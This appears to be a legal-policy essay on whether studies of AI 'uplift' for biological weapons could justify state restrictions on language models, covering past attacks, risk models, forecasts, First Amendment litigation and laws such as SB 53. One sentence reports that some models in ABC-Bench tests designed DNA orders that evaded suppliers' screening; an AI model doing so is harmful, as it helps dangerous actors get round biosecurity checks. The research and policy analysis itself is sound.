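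Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, is the case experts cite most often. It had tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and collected hundreds of millions of dollars. The attack killed 13 people in a crowded, enclosed space. Bergen, in CTC Sentinel, considers that a small number given those resources. The cult had also tried to use biological agents, but those attempts killed nobody.

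Later groups fell short at other stages. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but a former CIA officer who led operations against the bombers told Bergen that the blasts, not the chlorine, killed people. The Islamic State taxed a population larger than New York City's but made only weak mustard gas. Would-be terrorists in Britain, Germany and India worked on the same plant toxin between 2003 and 2025, but none of them used it.

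Binder counts 32 plots that plotters are known to have abandoned, and in 12 of them the plotters went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons. This matters for the *Alvarez* claim because a restriction that deters someone from a biological attack may replace a much larger harm with a smaller one.

Binder concludes that most of these people lacked relevant skills, and that sophisticated biological work was extremely rare and confined to criminals with inside access. The FBI blamed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 on a government scientist who researched biological weapons. A companion database lists 541 individuals, but the education level of 393 is unknown. Fifty-four of the other 148 had some postgraduate education, though often in a field such as medicine. A court should be careful with these figures, because newspapers are more likely to mention a doctorate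 than the lack of one.

Binder found 12 people who each killed five or more victims in chemical or biological crimes, 203 in total. All had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one is known to have had an advanced education. Crude chemical killing evidently does not require much knowledge, so a language model may add little to it. A state would have a stronger case for restricting help with biological attacks, where skill seems to have mattered more.

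The developer could argue that 35 years of very rare and mostly unsuccessful biological attacks show no actual problem. The state could answer that attacks were rare because the work was difficult, and that a model might make it easier. Aum Shinrikyo's failure doesn't settle the argument, because its scientists may have lacked the patient troubleshooting that a model offers, or they may have failed because of secrecy, haste and organisational problems that a chatbot would not have fixed. The database has no comparison group that could distinguish between these explanations.

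Bergen also gives a cautionary example of a mistaken forecast. After the attacks of September 2001, senior American officials became convinced that terrorists were close to having weapons of mass destruction, and that fear helped take the country to war in Iraq. Bergen still thinks the danger from AI and synthetic biology is real, largely because the warnings now come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. A judge might give that reason less weight than Bergen does, since those leaders are also describing the power of their own products.

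### Multiplying uplift into harm

A risk model divides the path to an attack into steps, puts a number on each and multiplies them. In a simple version,

attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of laboratory success × chance of a working weapon × chance of avoiding detection

Multiplying the result by the average number of deaths per attack gives expected deaths per year. The chance of each step has to be estimated assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

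The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that five people a year attempt an attack, 2 per cent of them succeed in the laboratory, 10 per cent of those produce a working weapon, and half of those avoid detection. That gives 5 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.005 attacks per year, or one every 200 years. If an attack kills 10,000 people on average, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year. If a laboratory trial found a risk ratio of 2, the laboratory success rate in this example would rise to 4 per cent.

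| What else changes when laboratory success doubles | Attacks per year | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0100 | 2 times |
| The extra people who succeed are ten times less likely to make a working weapon | 0.0055 | 1.1 times |
| Half as many again make an attempt | 0.0150 | 3 times |
| The chance of avoiding detection falls from 50 to 25 per cent | 0.0050 | No change |

Total risk doubles only in the first row, where the other steps stay the same, and only if someone in the group can complete the later steps. If nobody in this group could ever produce a working weapon, the risk would be zero with or without the model, however much it helped in the laboratory. A state that presented a risk ratio of 2 as a doubling of the danger would be assuming that the first row applies.

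A trial that measures one step also misses any help at the others. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a method that splits a model's instructions into steps, estimates each step's chance of success from similar known cases, and multiplies the chances. It then weights the result by expected casualties, drawn partly from historical attacks. In a 20-step procedure, for example, raising each step's chance of success from 90 to 95 per cent raises the chance that the whole procedure works from about 12 per cent to about 36 per cent.

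### Which inputs a trial can supply

| Input | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Past plots and criminal cases, then judgment |
| Laboratory success without a model | The comparison group in a laboratory trial, on a proxy task |
| Change in laboratory success with a model | The trial's risk ratio, for the models and people it tested |
| A working weapon | Histories of past programmes, then judgment |
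| Avoiding detection | Foiled plots that became public, then judgment |
| Deaths per attack | Past attacks and epidemics, then judgment |

Trials supply two of the six inputs. Written-plan trials might inform some of the others, but only through experts' forecasts of whether the plans would work.

Modellers fill the gaps with expert estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which experts consider a model's capabilities and estimate how much it would change each input, with a range for their uncertainty. To save effort, the procedure leaves some inputs unchanged, such as the number of attempts when it depends mainly on factors other than AI. That is sensible if new tools don't affect people's intentions, but no experiment has tested whether they do.

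The multiplication also assumes causation, because giving the later steps a chance above zero presupposes that laboratory success can lead to an attack. A risk model can estimate how large the harm would be if the links hold, but it can't prove that they do. The government's spreadsheet in *Playboy* failed because nobody had checked it in the field. A laboratory trial field-tests only one or two of the model's steps. For the rest, the state would be asking for the kind of inference that the justices accepted in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

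### Two published estimates

The most explicit published model for this problem comes from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimates the annual chance that one person or a very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. His six inputs are the number of people of each type, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the effect of law enforcement and other obstacles, the share who would try, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the resulting deaths.

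Righetti defines his AI scenario partly by the result of a randomized trial. He asks what would happen if AI enabled another 10 in every 100 STEM graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped people write satisfactory attack plans.

| | Without the AI help | With the AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02 to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15 to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

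The ranges in brackets are Righetti's 90 per cent intervals, and his estimates assume no new safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 per cent before and 0.6 per cent after. Their estimates are close to his, though they had read his reasoning first.

In Righetti's model, the share of these graduates who could make a virus rises elevenfold, from 1 to 11 per cent, while the chance of an epidemic rises about sevenfold. Part of that sevenfold increase comes from his assumption that the share of non-experts who would try also doubles, which no trial measures. If that share stayed the same, the risk with AI would be between 40 and 50 per cent lower, based on the rounded inputs in his summary. The doubling rests on judgment, and a developer's lawyer would ask what evidence supports it.

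Nobody has observed the ten-point gain either, though it falls just inside the confidence interval from Active Site's laboratory trial. That trial's tasks were also easier than making a complete virus of the kind Righetti has in mind.

The other estimate comes from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent in a scenario where AI models had several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

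These numbers look similar to Righetti's but are for a different event. In its later survey about the Active Site trial, the institute counted both laboratory accidents and attacks as human-caused. A law against giving the public help with weapons would prevent few accidents in professional laboratories, so a state could not treat the whole figure as the harm it was trying to stop.

The later survey also shows how forecasters convert laboratory uplift into harm. After learning that Active Site had found no significant benefit from models, 26 of 65 respondents lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for their estimates if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 5 per cent without. The median then rose to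 0.7 per cent, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk.

Multiplication would give that result if only part of the risk came from people whom the models help. For example, if novices accounted for a third of the original risk and the risk from them grew fivefold, the total would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. The respondents may have reasoned differently, and the institute did not ask them to divide the risk in this way.

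The respondents also disagreed widely. In the first survey, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range, whereas the top of Active Site's confidence interval for the effect of models is about 11 times the bottom. The estimates were much closer together in the second survey, but by then respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, and the forecasts may have contributed as much to the agreement as the result did. A trial ten times larger would give a far better estimate of how models affect novices' work in a laboratory, but it would not measure how many people will try to start an epidemic next year.

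## How each side would use the evidence in court

No US court is known to have ruled on an uplift study as of early December 2026, so lawyers can only predict how a judge would treat one. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. That suit may bring the subject of uplift to court, but it does not require a government to provide the proof that strict scrutiny demands, because the groups are not defending a law.

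Two suits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are better guides to procedure, though they don't concern weapons. They show how a challenge to an AI speech law reaches a judge and how early the judge has to decide.

### From complaint to ruling

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the state was forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok, and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state from enforcing the law during the case. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that he treated the summaries as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and thought it too early to say whether the law demanded more than necessary. He also said that xAI might have "a distinct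 possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

The other suit concerns a Minnesota law that bars companies from letting users create realistic fake nude images of identifiable people, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, and the law took effect on 1 August. According to AI Challenge Watch's case-tracking page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the trial judge refused an injunction mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed, and did not discuss whether the law was likely to be unconstitutional. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, blocked the law during the appeal, as MPR News'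 *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). A month later, Kosseff's *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (2026) still described the appeal as pending.

A developer challenging a weapons law would probably follow the same route:

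1. It sues the official who would enforce the law, usually the state attorney general, before the law takes effect or soon afterwards.
2. It asks for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would suffer harm that money could not repair, how that harm compares with the harm to the state, and where the public interest lies.
3. Both sides file documents and written statements from experts, and the judge may hold a short hearing.
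4. The losing side appeals at once, and the original case often waits.
5. If the dispute continues, the judge holds a trial without a jury, because the developer wants an order and not damages.

At the second step, the developer has to show that it is likely to win. But the state would bear the burden of proof at trial, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) that the state also bears it at this early stage. The developer can therefore succeed by pointing to a gap in the state's evidence, without running its own study.

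The state would have a few weeks to assemble that evidence. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the largest laboratory trial, needed more than a year just to set it up, so a state that waited until a developer sued to seek such a study would be too late. It would have to rely on the legislative record and studies that others had already published. The government may still add research done after the law passed, as it tried to do with its spreadsheet in *Playboy*, but mostly once the case goes to trial.

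A constitutional challenge can take years to reach trial. In October 2023 California's governor signed two laws requiring large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions and climate risks, and business groups sued in 2024. The appeals court heard argument in January 2026 and ruled in November, but only on whether the state could enforce the laws in the meantime (Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). The trial judge has yet to decide whether they are constitutional. A climate report is still useful after three years, but an uplift study would by then describe a language model several generations old.

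### What a judge would admit

Uplift studies would come into court through expert witnesses. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the side that offers an expert must show that the expert's opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask whether the method can be tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs and whether the field accepts it.

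A randomized laboratory trial does well on these questions. Active Site registered its main test in advance, measured results mostly with instruments and published an interval showing the uncertainty in its estimate. Trials of written plans do worse because the graders' error rate is unknown, though an expert could still testify reliably that access to the model raised the scores. A red-teaming exercise has no comparison group and its details are often secret, so an expert relying on one would have little method to defend beyond personal experience. A witness who presented a risk model would have to justify every estimated input.

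The state's expert would have the most difficulty moving from a study's results to an opinion about attacks. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), a case about a worker's cancer, the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. A developer would ask the judge to admit the opinion that the model raised novices' success at growing cells, which is close to the data, but to exclude the opinion that the model makes an epidemic more likely, which goes far beyond the data.

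A judge is less likely to exclude the studies here than in an injury suit, because the rule for excluding expert evidence exists largely to keep weak science from juries. A judge who decides alone can hear everything and give little weight to the weak parts, and judges are even less strict about evidence at the preliminary stage. The state would therefore probably get most of its studies before the judge, but would have more difficulty persuading the judge that they prove enough.

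Developers leave gaps in the biological results they publish, sometimes for good reason. A court can deal with this by letting only the lawyers and named experts read the full version, or by having the judge read it in private. That works well if the company suing the state also ran the study. But if xAI sued and the state relied on Anthropic's trials, the state would need documents from a company outside the lawsuit, and xAI's lawyers would need to see a competitor's secrets to cross-examine. Both are possible but unlikely in the weeks before a preliminary ruling. If the state could cite only the published summary, it would be relying on scores without the methods behind them.

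### Matching the trial to the law

A sound study can still compare the wrong things for the law at issue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large laboratory trial has four groups. Five per cent of people succeed with the internet alone, 13 per cent with the best model anyone can download, 8 per cent with a company's new model as sold, and 15 per cent with that new model after researchers switch off its safeguards.

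To defend a law that requires every developer to keep safeguards on, the state has to show what the unguarded model would add. Compared with the internet, it adds 10 percentage points. The safeguards remove 7 of those points, which is good evidence that the requirement works. This kind of law fits the existing research best because most published uplift trials compare an unguarded model with the internet. But few trials include a group that uses the model with its safeguards on, and without one the state can't show how much the safeguards prevent.

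A law that limits only the new model should be judged by comparing that model with its rival, because people who cannot use the new model can download the rival. The limit therefore lowers their success rate from 15 to 13 per cent, and the new model's 10-point gain over the internet is irrelevant. Reflection's trial of its model Beam against Kimi K3 had the right design for this kind of law but was too small to settle much.

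The downloadable rival also weakens the safeguard law if that law cannot reach it. Someone the new model refuses would switch to the rival and succeed 13 per cent of the time instead of 8. A state would do best with a rule that covers every model of similar ability, but it has little power over a file that a foreign company has already put on the internet.

| Kind of law | Comparison it needs | Gain in the invented trial | Closest published trials |
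|---|---|---|---|
| All developers must keep safeguards on | Unguarded model against the internet, plus the same model with safeguards | 10 points, of which safeguards remove 7 | Anthropic's plan trials; the Active Site trial |
| Limit on one new model | New model against the best model people can already get | 2 points | Beam against Kimi K3 |
| Developers must publish safety tests | Perhaps none, if a court applies a lower standard | Not applicable | Any trial showing that the information matters |

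### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The laws states have passed are closest to the last row. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 53 the first U.S. law of its kind and a less strict version of the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A California Assembly committee called it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built around the same elements.

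SB 53, reproduced as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not ban any model or any answer a model gives. If the developer of a covered model has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law does not require specific tests, so a company can comply without running an uplift trial.

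The statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, if that help would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad kind of model behind chatbots. In effect, the legislature chose the internet without AI as the baseline. The definition therefore excludes a model that merely repeats a textbook, but not one that merely matches a free rival model. That baseline suits the question in *Brown* about what a model's speech adds, but it doesn't help with the question in *Alvarez* about what people would use instead.

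"Expert-level assistance" is also a weaker test than uplift. The model in Amazon's trial met that test in most ratings of the chemical plans, but it did not measurably improve the plans' technical quality.

If California later wanted to ban certain answers, its record for SB 53 would not be enough. The legislature found that "there is concern" that advanced systems could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including from biological attacks, and it cited an expert report to the governor and testimony at hearings. Those findings describe a possibility. The legislature also found that models behind the frontier may come to pose such risks and may need further legislation, which a developer could quote to argue that the law leaves similar dangers unaddressed. These weaknesses matter little for a duty to publish, but after *Playboy* a legislature that wants to restrict speech should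 put the studies themselves into the record.

New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced it with a version much closer to California's law. The replacement bill, which the New York State Senate publishes, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and the same exclusion. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer that fails to publish what the law requires, or violates its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts and paying a share of the regulator's costs. A developer might argue that this amounts to a licence to speak, though the filing does not depend on how safe the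 model is.

The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team in November and that registration has opened. A developer that sued now would have to explain the delay, as xAI did in Minnesota.

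#### The standard for a duty to publish

Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three standards that a judge might apply to a law requiring a company to publish information. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone says. Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. Under a more lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, a factual and uncontroversial disclosure only has to be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer* and few survive strict scrutiny, so the choice between them often decides the case.

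The Ninth Circuit treated the emissions reports and climate-risk reports required by California's climate laws differently. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), explains that companies must still report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because those are facts about a business and pass intermediate scrutiny. The court applied strict scrutiny to the climate-risk reports and found that California was likely to lose, because those reports would have made companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and give their own judgments on a politically contested subject.

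A developer would argue that SB 53's risk assessments are the same thing, since they are also forecasts within a state-prescribed framework. It would also cite two Ninth Circuit rulings that Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss. In one, the court blocked a law that made online services report on risks to children, because it required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. In the other, the court blocked required reports on how social media companies moderate posts about hate speech and misinformation.

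California can reasonably respond that SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and tests, then requires it to publish its choices and results. A statement that ten participants earned a certain average mark reports a past event. The social media ruling suggested that a state may require companies to disclose moderation policies they already have, and a safety framework looks similar. Biological weapons are also a less divisive subject than climate policy. But scientific disagreement can count as controversy too. Courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. If a state made developers warn that their models help people build weapons, they would immediately raise the same objection, and the null results would be their best evidence.

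If a court applied strict scrutiny to SB 53, uplift studies would help the state less than it might expect. The Ninth Circuit faulted California for offering no relevant evidence that requiring companies to report their suppliers' emissions would reduce those emissions. For SB 53, the equivalent would be evidence that publishing risk assessments prevents attacks. An uplift trial cannot provide that evidence, because it tests only whether a model helps people in a laboratory.

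### The state's case for a restriction

The state would need all the evidence it could find to defend the opening hypothetical law, which forbids models that give detailed help toward a biological weapon. Its lawyers would first argue that several methods point the same way. Models outscore virologists on laboratory questions, novices do far better on test questions with models than with the internet alone, biologists wrote better protocols with Anthropic's models, and Active Site's pooled analysis leaned toward a benefit. The state would add that each method has its own flaw, and that different flaws are unlikely to all produce the same error.

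The developer's best reply is that the effect of AI help shrinks as the tests become more realistic. It is large on test questions, mixed for written plans and uncertain in laboratory work. The age of the models can't easily explain this, because the novices in both the test-question and laboratory studies used models from roughly the middle of 2025. The small number of people who finished the laboratory tasks might explain it, as might the participants' skill. But a judge who saw the pattern would hesitate to treat a high quiz score as confirmation of any later step in the causal chain.

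The state would then argue that the effect is growing, from no significant uplift in Anthropic's 2024 plan trial to large gains in marks in 2025 and 2026. The developer would answer that those trials differed too much to compare, and it would be right about the size of the trend. The state has stronger support for the direction of the trend from benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, where the questions stay much the same and scores have risen from one generation of models to the next.

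National security would be the state's most valuable argument if a court accepted it. The state would ask for the deference that the Supreme Court showed in *Humanitarian Law Project*. But the Court was deferring to the federal government, so Congress could make the argument much more forcefully than California could, especially if intelligence officials testified about what particular groups had tried to do. A state attorney general can offer published studies and outside experts, but little that a court would regard as special knowledge.

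The state could also cite forecasts such as Righetti's to argue that the harm would be severe. A judge could accept that and still ask for proof that the model affects the risk. The companies' own statements may be the state's most persuasive exhibits.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security measures and filters than it had used before. Its policy required them for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain biological and similar weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability, though it had not concluded that it did. OpenAI gave a similar explanation when it tightened the safeguards on its ChatGPT agent that summer.

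A state would argue that the industry itself considers these models dangerous. That overstates what the companies found. A company that must rule out danger takes precautions even when its evidence is inconclusive, but the same evidence would not be enough for a state to defend its law under strict scrutiny.

The table below uses confidence intervals to show the difference. It assumes that a company adds safeguards unless a trial rules out a doubling of the success rate. The interval in the top row comes from the Active Site trial's main result, and the others are invented.

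| 95% interval for the risk ratio | Company that must rule out a doubling | State that must prove some uplift | State that must prove a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 to 2.62 | Adds safeguards | Fails | Fails |
| 0.8 to 1.5 | Adds nothing | Fails | Fails |
| 1.2 to 3.5 | Adds safeguards | Succeeds | Fails |
| 2.2 to 6.0 | Adds safeguards | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A company can be right to act on the top row, because it pays for its own filters and can remove them next month if a better trial comes out. A law binds companies that disagree and takes much longer to undo.

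Installing filters is still some evidence that a company takes the danger seriously, because filters cost money and annoy legitimate biologists. A cross-examiner would ask whether the company also wanted to impress regulators or customers. The developer could also argue that the industry's voluntary safeguards have already dealt with the problem, so the law would add little. The state would answer that companies can withdraw voluntary safeguards. Even under SB 53, a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

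#### When the plaintiff ran the study

A state's case is stronger if the company suing it published the result. Courts normally distrust out-of-court statements, but the rules of evidence let one side use the other side's own statements against it. If Anthropic challenged a weapons law, the state could show the judge the ratio of 2.53 from the company's Claude Opus 4 trial without calling anyone who worked on the trial to testify. Anthropic would have trouble arguing that its own trials were worthless. SB 53 also forbids covered developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, apart from reasonable ones made in good faith, so a company that told the public one thing and the judge another would face difficult questions about the inconsistency.

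The company could still explain its result by pointing to the trial's small groups and the limits of a ratio of scores. Publishing a finding doesn't commit the company to the state's interpretation of it, and a careful report that states its limits may help the company more than the state.

The same result loses much of this force against a different plaintiff. xAI, for example, has never vouched for Anthropic's trials and could freely challenge them. The state's expert could still rely on the trials if specialists in the field reasonably do, but would have to defend their design without having run them.

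A developer that expects to challenge a law has less reason to publish a trial with a striking result, or to run one with an internet-only group. Nothing suggests that Anthropic had litigation in mind when it cut back on controlled trials, but whatever its reasons, the cutback would leave a state defending a law about current models with studies of earlier ones.

### The developer's case

A developer would not need to prove that its model is harmless, so its lawyers could focus on what the studies leave out. They would start with the proxy tasks, comparing them to the noise and word-completion measures that the Supreme Court rejected as proof of causation in *Brown*.

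The state would have a better reply than California had in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The studies test growing cells and assembling DNA because an attacker would need to do both. The state would also quote Justice Alito's warning about evidence that no one can realistically obtain. But Alito wrote for only two justices, and the majority opinion contains no exception for evidence that would be immoral to collect.

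The law's challengers would next cite the null results, especially the Active Site trial's. The state could answer that the trial had too little statistical power to show that models don't help, but it would still have to prove direct causation.

The developer would argue that nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with a model's help. The state would answer that the law is meant to prevent the first one. Who wins this argument depends on whether the judge defines the problem as attacks or as untrained people getting competent help.

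Lawyers for the developer would also argue that the state could reduce the danger without restricting speech. The Ninth Circuit told California that it could have cut emissions directly instead of making companies write about them. Similarly, a state could regulate the sale of synthetic DNA and laboratory supplies, or punish people who try to make weapons. An uplift trial doesn't test how well these alternatives work, so the state would need separate evidence that they fall short. It has a little from the ABC-Bench tests, in which some models designed DNA orders that got past suppliers' checks. This suggests that screening alone may not be enough, but a developer would reply that the state should then improve the screening.

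The developer would object that the laboratory trial tested models that companies have long since replaced. The state would respond that newer models are more capable, so they should provide at least as much uplift as the trial found. The state is probably right if uplift is measured against using the internet.

An older study may overstate the benefit of limiting one company's model, because the free alternatives improve as well. In the invented trial, the success rate is 15 per cent with the company's unguarded new model, 13 with the best downloadable model and 5 with the internet. Suppose that a year earlier the rates were 9, 6 and 5. Over that year, the company's model increased its advantage over the internet from 4 points to 10, but its advantage over the best downloadable model shrank from 3 points to 2. A state relying on the older study would understate the danger of language models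 in general and overstate what it could achieve by limiting this one.

The Supreme Court dealt with outdated facts in an earlier speech case, *Ashcroft*. The law in that case, passed in 1998, made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors sexual material that was harmful to them. When the justices considered it in 2004, the trial judge's findings were five years old, and Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that they no longer reflected current technology. The Court kept the injunction in place and sent the case back for a trial on up-to-date facts. The government lost that trial in 2007. No one was ever prosecuted under the law, because the courts had blocked it from the start.
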